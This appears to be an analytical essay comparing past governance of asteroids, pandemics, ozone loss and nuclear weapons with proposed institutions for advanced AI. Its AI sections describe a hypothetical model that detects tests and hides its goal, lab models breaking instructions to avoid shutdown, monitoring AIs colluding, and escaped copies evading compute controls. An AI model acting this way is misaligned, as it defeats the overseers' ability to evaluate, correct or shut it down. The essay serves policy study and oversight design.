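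This false alarm did little harm beyond taking up some telescope time and prompting some worrying headlines. Nobody had to argue in January about whether 1.3 per cent was high enough to mention, because they had settled that years before. If the chance had passed 10 per cent, the network would have issued another alert. According to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*, that is the agreed threshold for starting to plan on the ground.

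It was also an easy test, because SMPAG concluded that it was too early to plan a mission. The asteroid was nearly eight years away and might be too small to qualify for one. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin complain in *Enabling planetary defense* (2026) that the public saw only "the activation of a plan to make a plan". Several countries could attempt a deflection, but none has a clear mandate, and SMPAG has pointed out that no nation seems willing to take responsibility.

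If the asteroid had stayed on course, countries' interests would also have differed. The places it might have hit lay along a line from the eastern Pacific through South America and Africa to South Asia. A mission that pushed the asteroid only part of the way along this line could have moved the impact from one country to another. According to SMPAG's legal working group (SMPAG, 2021), no country is obliged to help others in any particular way. But a country that tries to help and diverts the asteroid onto another may have to pay for the damage, even if it took all reasonable care. A cautious government might therefore prefer to do nothing.

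### A rehearsal in space

The United States had at least tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* reports that DART hit at more than 22,000 kilometres per hour and cut Dimorphos's orbital period of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes.

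This was much more than scientists had predicted. The crash threw rubble backwards, and the recoil pushed the asteroid forwards. Nobody could calculate the recoil accurately without knowing what the asteroid was made of. In November 2026 the European spacecraft Hera sent back closer observations, which contained more surprises. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes a crater spanning the asteroid's entire width, chaotic tumbling, and hundreds of boulders orbiting the pair.

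The push changed Dimorphos's speed by only about 3 millimetres per second. That change alone would move an asteroid about 95 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been after one year, and about 950 kilometres after ten. Orbital mechanics makes the real distances larger, but an early push still achieves far more than a late one, which is a strong argument for preparing in advance. The large gap between the predicted and actual push is another, because a planner who had to rely on the predictions in an emergency would have got the push badly wrong.

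Only a few countries paid for all this. Germany contributed about €130 million to Hera, roughly 37 per cent of its funding, while most countries contributed nothing and will get the same protection. This free riding did little harm because asteroid protection is cheap enough for one rich country to buy by itself.

### Pandemics

Governments had plenty of warning about pandemics. In 2003 SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, spread to more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. In 2005 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the International Health Regulations, which required every country to improve its ability to detect outbreaks and to tell the WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an event might be an international emergency. Mengesha values compulsory reports with deadlines like this because they give governments the same information at the same time.

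Each country had to pay for its own laboratories and staff, and most missed a 2012 deadline for having them ready. Reporting an outbreak also put a country's trade and tourism at risk while everyone else benefited from the warning, so governments had a reason to delay. The WHO could declare an emergency and recommend what to do, but it couldn't fine governments, and it needed a government's consent to send in inspectors.

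The WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China. This was the kind of public fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought people need because it gives everyone permission to act, but many governments did little until March.

Many of the plans were also for the wrong disease. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) calls Covid-19 a "black elephant", a catastrophe that experts widely predicted and governments ignored. New Zealand, like many other countries, had planned narrowly for influenza. Its officials had not considered closing the border or running quarantine hotels, which turned out to be their most effective measures. New Zealand did well because it could improvise and because it is a remote group of islands.

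In October 2019, just before the Covid-19 pandemic, several organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both had many deaths in the pandemic, while New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had very few.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their deaths up to 1 July 2020. Deaths had a correlation of 0.31 with the Index and 0.37 with a second set of scores, from evaluations in which outside experts take part. Both correlations are weak, and countries rated as better prepared tended to report slightly more deaths, not fewer. *The role of universal health coverage and global health security nexus* found no association between the Index and either deaths or infections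 in Africa.

Raw death counts can mislead because some countries record a smaller share of their deaths than others. Suppose a well-prepared country has 1,000 Covid deaths per million people and records them all, while a badly prepared one has 2,000 and records a quarter of them. The second country reports only 500, so its death rate appears to be half the first country's when it is actually twice as high.

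A country's death rate also depends on the age of its people. Suppose the disease kills 5 per cent of the old people it infects and 0.1 per cent of the young. If everyone is equally likely to be infected, the death rate among infected people will be more than three times as high in a country where 15 per cent of people are old as in one where 3 per cent are. Rich countries tend to have high scores, good records and many old people, so both problems make preparation look worse than it was.

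*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems and for differences in income. The table shows how deaths 300 days after a country's first case differed for each 10 per cent on the Index.

| Deaths counted | Difference in death rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
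| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

Preparation may have helped, but even the most favourable of these results is compatible with it having had no effect. The link between preparation and fewer deaths was stronger after 100 days, when deaths were 16 per cent lower, perhaps because good preparation delayed the worst of the disease but didn't prevent it.

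The result in Europe also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 the better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55). They may have been better at distributing vaccines, or the virus may have reached the well-connected ones first.

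*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* compared official Covid deaths in the first wave with the total number of deaths above normal. It concluded that Covid probably caused most of the excess deaths that were not officially attributed to it, which supports the suspicion that the records were incomplete. The corrected studies are more believable than the early ones, but none can show that preparation lowered death rates, because countries that prepare well also tend to be well governed in other ways.

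The Covid-19 pandemic led WHO members to tighten the International Health Regulations in 2024 and adopt a separate pandemic agreement in 2025. The United States, which had the highest score for pandemic preparedness in 2019, left the WHO in January 2026.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. They based this on theory and some laboratory chemistry, and had not measured any ozone loss. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans because of the predicted danger. CFCs were profitable, but the ban was easier because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants worked just as well.

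International agreement took longer, partly because scientific estimates of eventual ozone loss were falling in the early 1980s, which made it harder to demand sacrifices. In March 1985, 20 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Vienna Convention, agreeing to share research and cooperate, but not to cut CFCs by any particular amount. About eight weeks later, British scientists reported an ozone hole that nobody had predicted, with ozone over their Antarctic station falling by over 30 per cent each spring.

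When scientists reported the ozone hole, diplomats already had a treaty, the Vienna Convention, as well as a list of contacts and an agreed way to add rules to the treaty. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, only two and a half years after the Convention and before scientists had established what caused the hole. They would probably have needed longer without the Convention, though they might have agreed to weaker rules if the hole had not been found.

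The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak to save the ozone layer. It only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, so chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising. But the diplomats had included a procedure for tightening the cuts. If members couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption could adjust the limits for everyone, without each parliament having to ratify the change. Members used this procedure in 1990 to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring that forward to 1996 for rich countries. Adding a new chemical to the list still needed ratification.

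CFC producers bore the first costs, but there were few of them, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. It could also sell the substitutes. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund that richer members paid into. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

The conflict of interest was also milder than it looks. A US government estimate put the benefits of cutting CFCs at dozens of times the cost to Americans, even if no other country joined. The United States therefore stood to gain by acting alone, unlike Barrett and Dannenberg's students, who each got back 20 cents for every extra euro they put in. The ozone case is encouraging because it shows that countries can cooperate when the largest of them would gain by going first, but it offers little help to a company that expects to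 lose its market by doing so.

The ban faced a serious test in 2018, when scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising for several years. The illegal producers had hidden their factories from inspectors, but monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected the gas in the air and helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government clamped down and emissions fell. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by around 2066.

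Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those too. They had made their mistakes easy to correct, as Collingridge advised.

### Nuclear weapons

A few scientists tried to prevent a nuclear arms race before anyone had used an atomic bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to discuss control of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, but he persuaded neither. By the time governments negotiated, everyone knew what the weapons did to a city, but only the United States had any.

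In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN. It drew on an earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Peaceful and military nuclear work begin with the same materials, so an inspector in a national plant would always have to guess at the owner's intentions. The report therefore proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country caught doing such work alone would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. If a country seized a plant on its territory, the others would have perhaps a year before it could make a bomb.

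Baruch added that the permanent members of the UN Security Council should have no veto over punishments. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and working out the details of control later.

Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Stalin was building. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which went on to test its own bomb in 1949.

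Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, though some people blame Baruch for insisting on the veto clause, which Acheson thought unnecessary. The American navy didn't help by exploding two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the negotiations. But Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, before Baruch had any plan to present, and a police state was unlikely to let foreigners run its mines. The Soviet Union was also behind, and a country that is behind in a race has little reason to accept rules that would keep it there.

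Governments introduced modest controls on nuclear weapons over several decades, mostly after a scare. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear power and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries were to renounce nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear power and a promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

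IAEA inspectors count nuclear material and look for missing amounts large enough to matter. For planning purposes, they treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough to make one bomb possible. This method only works at sites the inspectors know about. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. Members responded in 1997 with an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take samples. Inspectors can also detect a problem without being able to stop it. In 1992 they found discrepancies in North Korea's figures, but the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

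President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or more countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The institutions are part of the reason, and so are American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own weapons. Luck also helped avert war, because no institution reliably prevented the accidents and misunderstandings that nearly started one.

One of these agreements now hinders planetary defence. Nuclear explosives may be the only available way to stop a very large asteroid, or one that astronomers find late, but the legal working group concluded that the 1963 test ban forbids any nuclear explosion in space, whatever its purpose. Kendal and colleagues think there is some room for a looser reading, since the treaty was meant to protect the human environment. The ban was sensible, but the diplomats who wrote it hadn't imagined this emergency and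 left no quick way round it. The Security Council could authorise an exception, unless one of its five permanent members vetoed it.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

These dangers differ from AI in ways that affect which of their institutions are worth copying.

| | Does the danger adapt to defences? | Who profits from its source? | What can outsiders measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | No | Nobody | Size and path |
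| Pandemics | Viruses evolve but don't plan | Hardly anyone | Cases and deaths, often late |
| Ozone loss | The gases don't, though cheats do | A few producers, who could switch | Gases in the air |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments can hide them | Governments seeking power or safety | Uranium, plutonium and explosions |
| AI | It might, deliberately | Companies, governments and users | Chips and electricity, but not what a model will do |

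An agreed alarm for AI is worth having, but it would have to work differently from the one for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact from laws of motion, but there is no comparable way to establish that an AI has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control. An AI might also behave well whenever it detects a test, while an asteroid's course doesn't depend on being watched. An AI alarm would therefore have to be triggered by something people can observe, such as a model breaking into a computer that its operators had told it to leave alone.

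Covid-19 also showed that an alarm needs to oblige somebody to act. The WHO declared its emergency in time, but governments could treat the declaration as information only. This lesson applies fully to AI, because it is about how people respond to alarms, and people haven't changed. If anything, it applies more strongly to AI, because a company that responds to an alarm may lose customers to one that doesn't.

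The Montreal Protocol's adjustable limits are probably the best thing for an AI agreement to copy. Negotiators didn't have to get the limits right in 1987, because governments could tighten them later without negotiating a new treaty. But governments had years between revisions, and frontier AI developers release new models within days of each other. An AI agreement would need a smaller body, trusted by governments, that could change the limits between meetings.

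Boyd and Wilson suggest preparing for harmful states of affairs, such as a widespread loss of electricity, whatever their cause. This approach would have helped countries that had planned for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. It suits AI even better, because nobody knows what a misaligned AI would do. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or a machine. But such plans depend on the attack ending, and they would do little against an AI that kept adapting to the repairs.

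Rehearsal is partly useful for AI, as it is for asteroids. DART hit a harmless asteroid that was much like a dangerous one, so its unexpected results were useful. People can also rehearse with today's AI and check whether the right officials answer the telephone. But they can't rehearse with a superintelligence, and weaker models may not fail in the same way as one. Safely shutting down a thousand weak models would be poor evidence that people could safely shut down a model that understood how shutdowns work.

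Substitutes made the ozone agreements much easier, because other gases could keep customers' food cold. Superintelligence would be harder to replace. Specialised AI that can do little else might provide some of what people want from it, such as new medicines. But some governments and companies want to outdo their rivals at everything, and any substitute that let them do so would be just as dangerous as superintelligence.

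AI is also harder to measure than CFCs or nuclear material. CFCs can be measured in the atmosphere, and nuclear bombs need uranium that inspectors can weigh. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, since they are hard to make and big data centres are hard to hide, which is why some people want an AI agency modelled on nuclear inspection. But a data centre training a dangerous model can look identical to one training a harmless model. A finished model is also a file, so anyone who steals it can make more copies, which is impossible with uranium.

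The Baruch Plan's failure is the most worrying precedent, because nuclear weapons are the only one of the four dangers that governments wanted for themselves. In any AI treaty between unequally advanced rivals, both sides would likewise need to give things up in small steps, so that neither was ever badly exposed if the other cheated. That takes time, and the leader may think it would do better to use that time to extend its lead.

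People did not build a strong institution from theory alone in any of the four cases. The Vienna Convention comes closest, but it required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The asteroid bodies had evidence from the craters of past impacts, and the health regulations followed SARS. Mengesha observes that AI institutions would have to learn to coordinate before the kind of incident that usually prompts governments to create them, and with less time to respond. The IAEA got better inspection powers because Iraq had deceived it and governments were still able to change the rules afterwards.

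## Institutions proposed for advanced AI

Several writers have designed institutions that could be in place before an AI disaster. Some would only inform governments, while others would license developers, inspect data centres or disable chips. Considering how each would handle the same emergency makes them easier to compare.

Suppose a frontier developer has finished training its most capable model but hasn't released it. The model appears honest and helpful in every test. Two of the company's researchers examine its internal activity and discover that it recognises the tests and gives answers that hide its goal, which they can't identify. The developer still holds every copy. A rival in another country, which uses similar methods, will have an equally capable model in three months.

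The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, warned that as AI becomes more capable, scientists can't rule out a catastrophe, whether an AI causes it by itself or people use one to do harm (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*).

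Without an outside institution, only the company knows about the problem. Its executives can pause the model, but the rival may then release one with the same fault. Or they can keep training it until the warning sign disappears, which might remove the hidden aim or might only teach the model to hide it better. Company rules may not be enough either. Mengesha notes that under a scheme Anthropic proposed, a developer could lower its safeguards if someone else passed a capability threshold without them. Such a rule might restrain the developer for only three months.

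### Shared knowledge

The mildest proposals would keep governments informed about AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, and no country has more than two. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They must publish an annual assessment of the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and can issue briefs on pressing subjects in between. The UN describes the panel as an early-warning system, but its members can't make or enforce rules or tell governments which policies to adopt. The panel doesn't cover military AI.

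The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) warned that the evidence governments need may arrive too late, which is in effect the Collingridge dilemma. The panel also found over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, but little evidence about whether any of them work. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

The panel assesses existing research and can't require companies to disclose anything, so in the example the developer wouldn't have to tell it about the model. If the developer published its discovery, the panel's members could explain it to every government, which would be useful because most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. But the developer and its rival would each decide what to do, and nobody could compel either of them. The panel took about three months from its first meeting to write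 the July report, which was fast for a new UN body, but the rival would have caught up in that time.

The panel costs little, and the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain paid for much of its work, with help from a private fund. But AP (2026) reports that the General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American representative said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The panel can't dictate anything, but American officials may expect other governments to base rules on its findings later. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so a panel that its government distrusts will have little influence where most of the danger would arise.

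Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member on the panel. In November 2026 a UN committee voted on a resolution that, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, Russia had drafted to support the panel and the related UN talks. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. America's European allies had voted for the panel's members in February, so some opponents may have disliked the resolution's wording or sponsor rather than the panel.

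In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (2023), Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed a body more like a statistics office. Its staff would keep a database of AI incidents in a standard format, register the AI systems with the largest effects on society, and publish basic facts about who spends money on AI and what they use it for. They would also suggest laws that countries could adopt.

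The rival's engineers could learn what to look for in their own model from an entry in the incident database, and this might be the most useful step anyone took in those three months. But the developer would have to submit the entry, and its lawyers would probably advise against it. The register of influential systems wouldn't help, because an unreleased model hasn't yet affected anyone. Aviation has partly solved a similar problem by letting pilots report near misses in confidence and protecting them from some penalties. An observatory could offer developers the same terms, but a developer that reported a problem would also give a competitor three months to overtake it, a risk pilots don't face.

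### Standards and shared research

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four bodies that governments, companies and researchers could set up together:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would try to agree on the risks, as climate scientists do in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do
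- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or build advanced AI and supply it to countries that would otherwise go without
- an AI Safety Project, a large international laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre CERN

The UN panel resembles the commission proposed in the 2023 paper, which Bengio helped to write. Ho and colleagues warned that a commission representing many countries might struggle to reach any scientific consensus, and that less formal groups of scientists might keep up with AI better.

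The Governance Organization would have more influence over the developer and its rival. Ho and colleagues take one of its methods from aviation, where countries turn away planes from places that don't meet international standards. Governments could similarly refuse to import AI from a country that the organisation hadn't certified. The organisation might only ask countries to report on themselves, or it might go as far as inspecting large data centres.

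In the example, a standard could require the developer to tell its national regulator about the hidden aim, and the regulator could order a pause. The organisation's staff could then ask the rival's government to make the rival run the same examination. If that government refused, the staff could withdraw its certificate, and other countries could stop buying its AI. This threat would worry a company with many foreign customers much more than one that worked mainly for its own country's army.

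The rival's government is the most likely to refuse, because the request to hold back would come just as its company was about to catch up. It might also suspect the developer of inventing the problem to protect its lead. Inspectors could establish whether the problem was real, but each government would worry that they might reveal its secrets or miss a secret programme elsewhere. Ho and colleagues point out that similar fears have made arms inspections hard to negotiate, and that attempts to agree on inspections for biological weapons failed.

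Another weakness is that countries usually take far longer than three months to agree on a standard. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries with frontier developers could deal with urgent risks first. That would be quicker, but countries outside the group might be less willing to accept its rules later.

The AI Safety Project's scientists could help the developer find out what goals its model has. They would need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a company might reasonably refuse to hand them over. Ho and colleagues reply that research into models' internal workings may not need the newest and most sensitive models. That is true of general research, but in this emergency the newest model is the one that must be examined. A big international laboratory might also draw away developers' safety researchers,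 including the two who noticed the problem.

The Frontier AI Collaborative could offer a rival country safe and useful AI in return for restraint. The AI would have to be very capable to be tempting, which might make it dangerous to share. Ho and colleagues say the Collaborative may have to exclude countries likely to use AI for violent purposes, but these may be the countries whose restraint others most need.

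Both of these bodies would be expensive, because frontier AI takes an enormous amount of computing power. They would also depend on people from the industry, because most of the people who understand frontier models well enough to regulate them have worked for the companies that build them. Ho and several of his co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others had ties to OpenAI. This doesn't make their analysis wrong, but it illustrates how a regulator could come to see things as the companies do.

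### National licences and a UN agency

Glenn would require developers to get a licence for AGI from national governments, with a UN agency overseeing the system. In 2025 the panel he chairs recommended a UN framework convention on AGI and a study of whether to create the agency. A framework convention, like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, leaves the details to later agreements.

A developer would have to show a regulator that its model was safe before releasing it, and the regulator could refuse or withdraw a licence. But the model in the example behaves perfectly in tests, so it might get a licence if the two researchers kept quiet. A licensing law would therefore have to make companies disclose everything they know about a model, and protect employees who report what their managers leave out.

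A licence that governs only release would also come too late if the model did harm inside the company. For example, the developer might never release the model but still use it to design its successor. Licensing would have to begin before training, when regulators know least about what the model will be like.

Established companies may like licences because they can afford the lawyers and tests, while a small competitor might not be able to. A government that decides who may build powerful AI could also deny licences to its critics, or keep the best models for its own police. Courts and published criteria would limit this abuse, though governments often withhold evidence from courts by citing national security.

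Licensing works best inside one country, where a government can send inspectors, impose fines and seize equipment. The UN agency couldn't do any of this to a company in a country that had stayed out of the convention. If the developer's country had joined and the rival's had not, the regulator could stop only the developer.

### Limits on computing power

Licensing officials have to recognise a dangerous model. A limit on computing power applies to every large model whatever its aims, so the inspectors who enforce it only have to count operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

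In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed two limits on AI computation. Nobody could use more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train a model, or run one at more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Manufacturers would build controls into AI chips, so that large groups of chips would stop working unless someone renewed their permission. Aguirre would also make developers of the most dangerous kinds of AI pay for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless.

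The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a much stricter plan later that year. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require supervision of training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Developers could add no more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training to an existing model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are advanced Nvidia AI chips, would have to register it and let inspectors monitor it. The treaty would still allow people to use today's AI.

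Aguirre's training limit is 1,000 times as high. Outsiders estimate that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is well under Aguirre's limit but about 20 times what Scher and colleagues would allow. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations today, which is Aguirre's limit, will need only 10<sup>24</sup>, Scher and colleagues' limit, in a little over six years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training.

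An H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so even at full speed 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A cheat who secretly linked 100 groups of that size could in theory reach that total in about a week, although slow connections between the groups would delay it. Inspectors would therefore have to look for hidden networks of small groups of chips, as well as large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

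Neither limit would reveal the hidden aim in the example, because inspectors would learn only how much computation had gone into the model. But a limit below the size of the developer's model would have made it illegal to train, and would have stopped the rival too if both countries had joined. This design does more than any other to remove the pressure of the three months, because the developer would no longer have to choose between pausing and keeping its lead.

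If the developer had trained its model before the limits took effect, officials could still forbid it from training the model much further. Under Aguirre's system, they might also withhold permission for the chips that run the model.

Governments would give up a lot for this protection, including any medicines and military advantages that larger models might have brought. The United States and China would both have to agree. According to AP, the American representative at the UN said her country would do all it could to accelerate AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist.

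A country outside the treaty could build what the members had agreed not to build. The draft would let members respond with increasingly severe measures, including force as a last resort. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept that risk of war, but those who think the danger is small will object that the treaty could start a war over a data centre.

Controls on chips would also give whoever ran them extraordinary power. An authority that could stop a dangerous model by refusing to renew its chips' permission to run could stop a rival country's banks in the same way, if they used the same kind of chip. Several countries could share the authority so that none could switch off chips alone, but then any one of them might be able to block a shutdown.

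The strongest argument for limiting computing power is that breaches would be relatively easy to detect. Ho and colleagues note that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power, which makes big projects easier to track. They also suggest that automated monitoring could check what a data centre is doing without exposing confidential information. But detection will stay easier only as long as dangerous models need big data centres.

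### Plans filed before the emergency

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority, to prepare for failures that are not prevented. Independent experts, serving in rotation, would write a library of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud companies, government agencies and operators of services such as electricity would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans, look for gaps and arrange regular exercises.

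In a fire at a block of flats, the caretaker might plan to lock the lifts and the fire brigade might plan to use them. Each plan could be sensible, and nobody would notice the conflict until the fire. Someone who had read both a year earlier could have fixed it with a telephone call.

The developer might have planned to disconnect the hidden model within a day, tell the registry and keep the model disconnected for 30 days. The rival might have promised to examine its own model if it heard that another developer had paused for this reason. Cloud companies might have agreed to search for unauthorised copies. If the rival had planned to speed up, or had filed no plan, the registry's staff would have known beforehand and could have tried to change that. If the rival's country ran a separate registry, officials would have to pass the warning on, perhaps through the incident channel that the United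 States and China have agreed to set up.

Each party would still decide for itself, but it would face a penalty for breaking its promise. A good plan might earn a company lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing resources. The company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

The size of the bond matters a great deal. Suppose the developer would gain *G* by ignoring the hidden aim, and there is a probability *q* that the authorities would find out. A bond of size *B* deters it only if

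*q* × *B* > *G*

If keeping its lead is worth $2 billion to the developer and it has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the bond must be more than $8 billion. Few companies would volunteer to post a bond that large. Protecting whistle-blowers could make detection more likely, and if the chance rose to 80 per cent, the bond would only need to exceed $2.5 billion.

Mengesha acknowledges that the registry has other weaknesses. Companies might file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. Governments might mistake a full registry for real preparation. Industry could persuade the experts to leave out awkward emergencies, and officials might add unlikely ones to enlarge their powers. The exercises are the best protection against false confidence, because a company that has promised to disconnect a model within a day would have to show that it can.

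The authority faces a problem whether it keeps the plans secret or publishes them. Mengesha would let many people read about the emergencies but restrict access to the plans, so the public couldn't judge whether the plans were any good. Publishing them would help criminals and perhaps the AI, since a model that had read the developer's plan could avoid the kinds of behaviour that lead to disconnection.

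Developers that want to keep their options open and governments that won't reveal what they would do in a crisis are the most likely to refuse to join. But Mengesha thinks the registry could begin with a few willing members, a set of emergencies, a reviewing body and regular exercises, perhaps within one country or between the United States and the United Kingdom. Separate registries could later join up if they used compatible procedures. Because it could start small, the registry is the easiest of the stronger designs to start soon, although the members who join willingly are probably those who would have behaved best anyway.

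### Many AIs checking one another

The Foresight Institute would object that most of these plans give a few people or machines too much power. It prefers a world of many AIs, each with limited abilities and access, and each kept in check by people and other AIs. No central authority would have to decide that the hidden model was dangerous.

In the example, other companies' AIs might audit the model's work, and its customers might use AIs to check what it told them. If one of these AIs noticed something odd, its owners could warn others and stop dealing with the model. The model would have access only to what each job required, which would limit the damage it could do before anyone noticed. The only means of enforcement would be contracts, ordinary law and refusal to cooperate.

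In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a close competitor makes a developer less careful. Under the Foresight Institute's design, however, a model nearly as capable as the one being inspected could be the best inspector available, and the danger is greatest when one system is far ahead of all the others. Both can be true, because the competition that makes companies careless also keeps any one of them from getting far ahead.

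Suppose five AIs check the model, and each has a 60 per cent chance of noticing that it is hiding something. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 per cent. If they are copies of one system and always make the same mistakes, the chance is 40 per cent, so the extra four add nothing. The rival uses similar methods to the developer, so its model may miss the same things, or even have the same hidden aim.

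The Foresight Institute itself warns that AIs meant to check one another might cooperate against people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that tests of single AI agents can't detect risks that emerge only when many agents interact, so somebody would need to test how these AIs behave together.

This design would duplicate work and deprive users of whatever one very powerful system could have achieved. The company or government in the lead would be the most likely to refuse it, since it would have to stay small enough for the others to restrain. Market competition alone won't keep it that small, so somebody would need the power to break up or restrict an AI that was pulling ahead, as competition authorities sometimes do with companies. That would bring back some of the central power the design is meant to avoid.

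### Can anyone still switch it off?

The developer in the example still holds every copy of its model and can disconnect all of them. The designs are less useful once that is no longer true.

| | Before anyone trains the model | While the developer holds every copy | Once copies have escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and observatory | Warn governments about the danger | Spread the news, if the developer shares it | Describe what happened |
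| Standards and licences | Forbid the training, if the rules cover it | Order the developer to stop running it | Punish the developer |
| Limits on computing power | Prevent the training | Cut off the chips, if they have controls | Leave the copies fewer places to run |
| Response registry | Rehearse | Start the agreed pauses | Help cloud companies search together |
| Many AIs | Limit what each system can reach | Detect it and refuse to deal with it | Defend other systems against it |

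Licences and most of the plans in a registry assume that a model will stop when an official orders a shutdown. The laboratory cases in which models disobeyed instructions in order to avoid shutdown give reason to doubt this, though those models did not defeat a determined human who could cut the power. People might also hesitate to shut down a model that already ran the developer's data centres.

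Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The UN panel's report points out that nobody can withdraw a model released this way. If the rival published its model before finding the hidden aim, neither a regulator nor the rival could get the copies back.

Limits on computing power would be less effective against escaped copies of a model than against the training of new models. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and some large models can run on 16 or fewer. An escaped copy could therefore run on hardware too small to require registration, though it would probably be slower and less able to improve itself.

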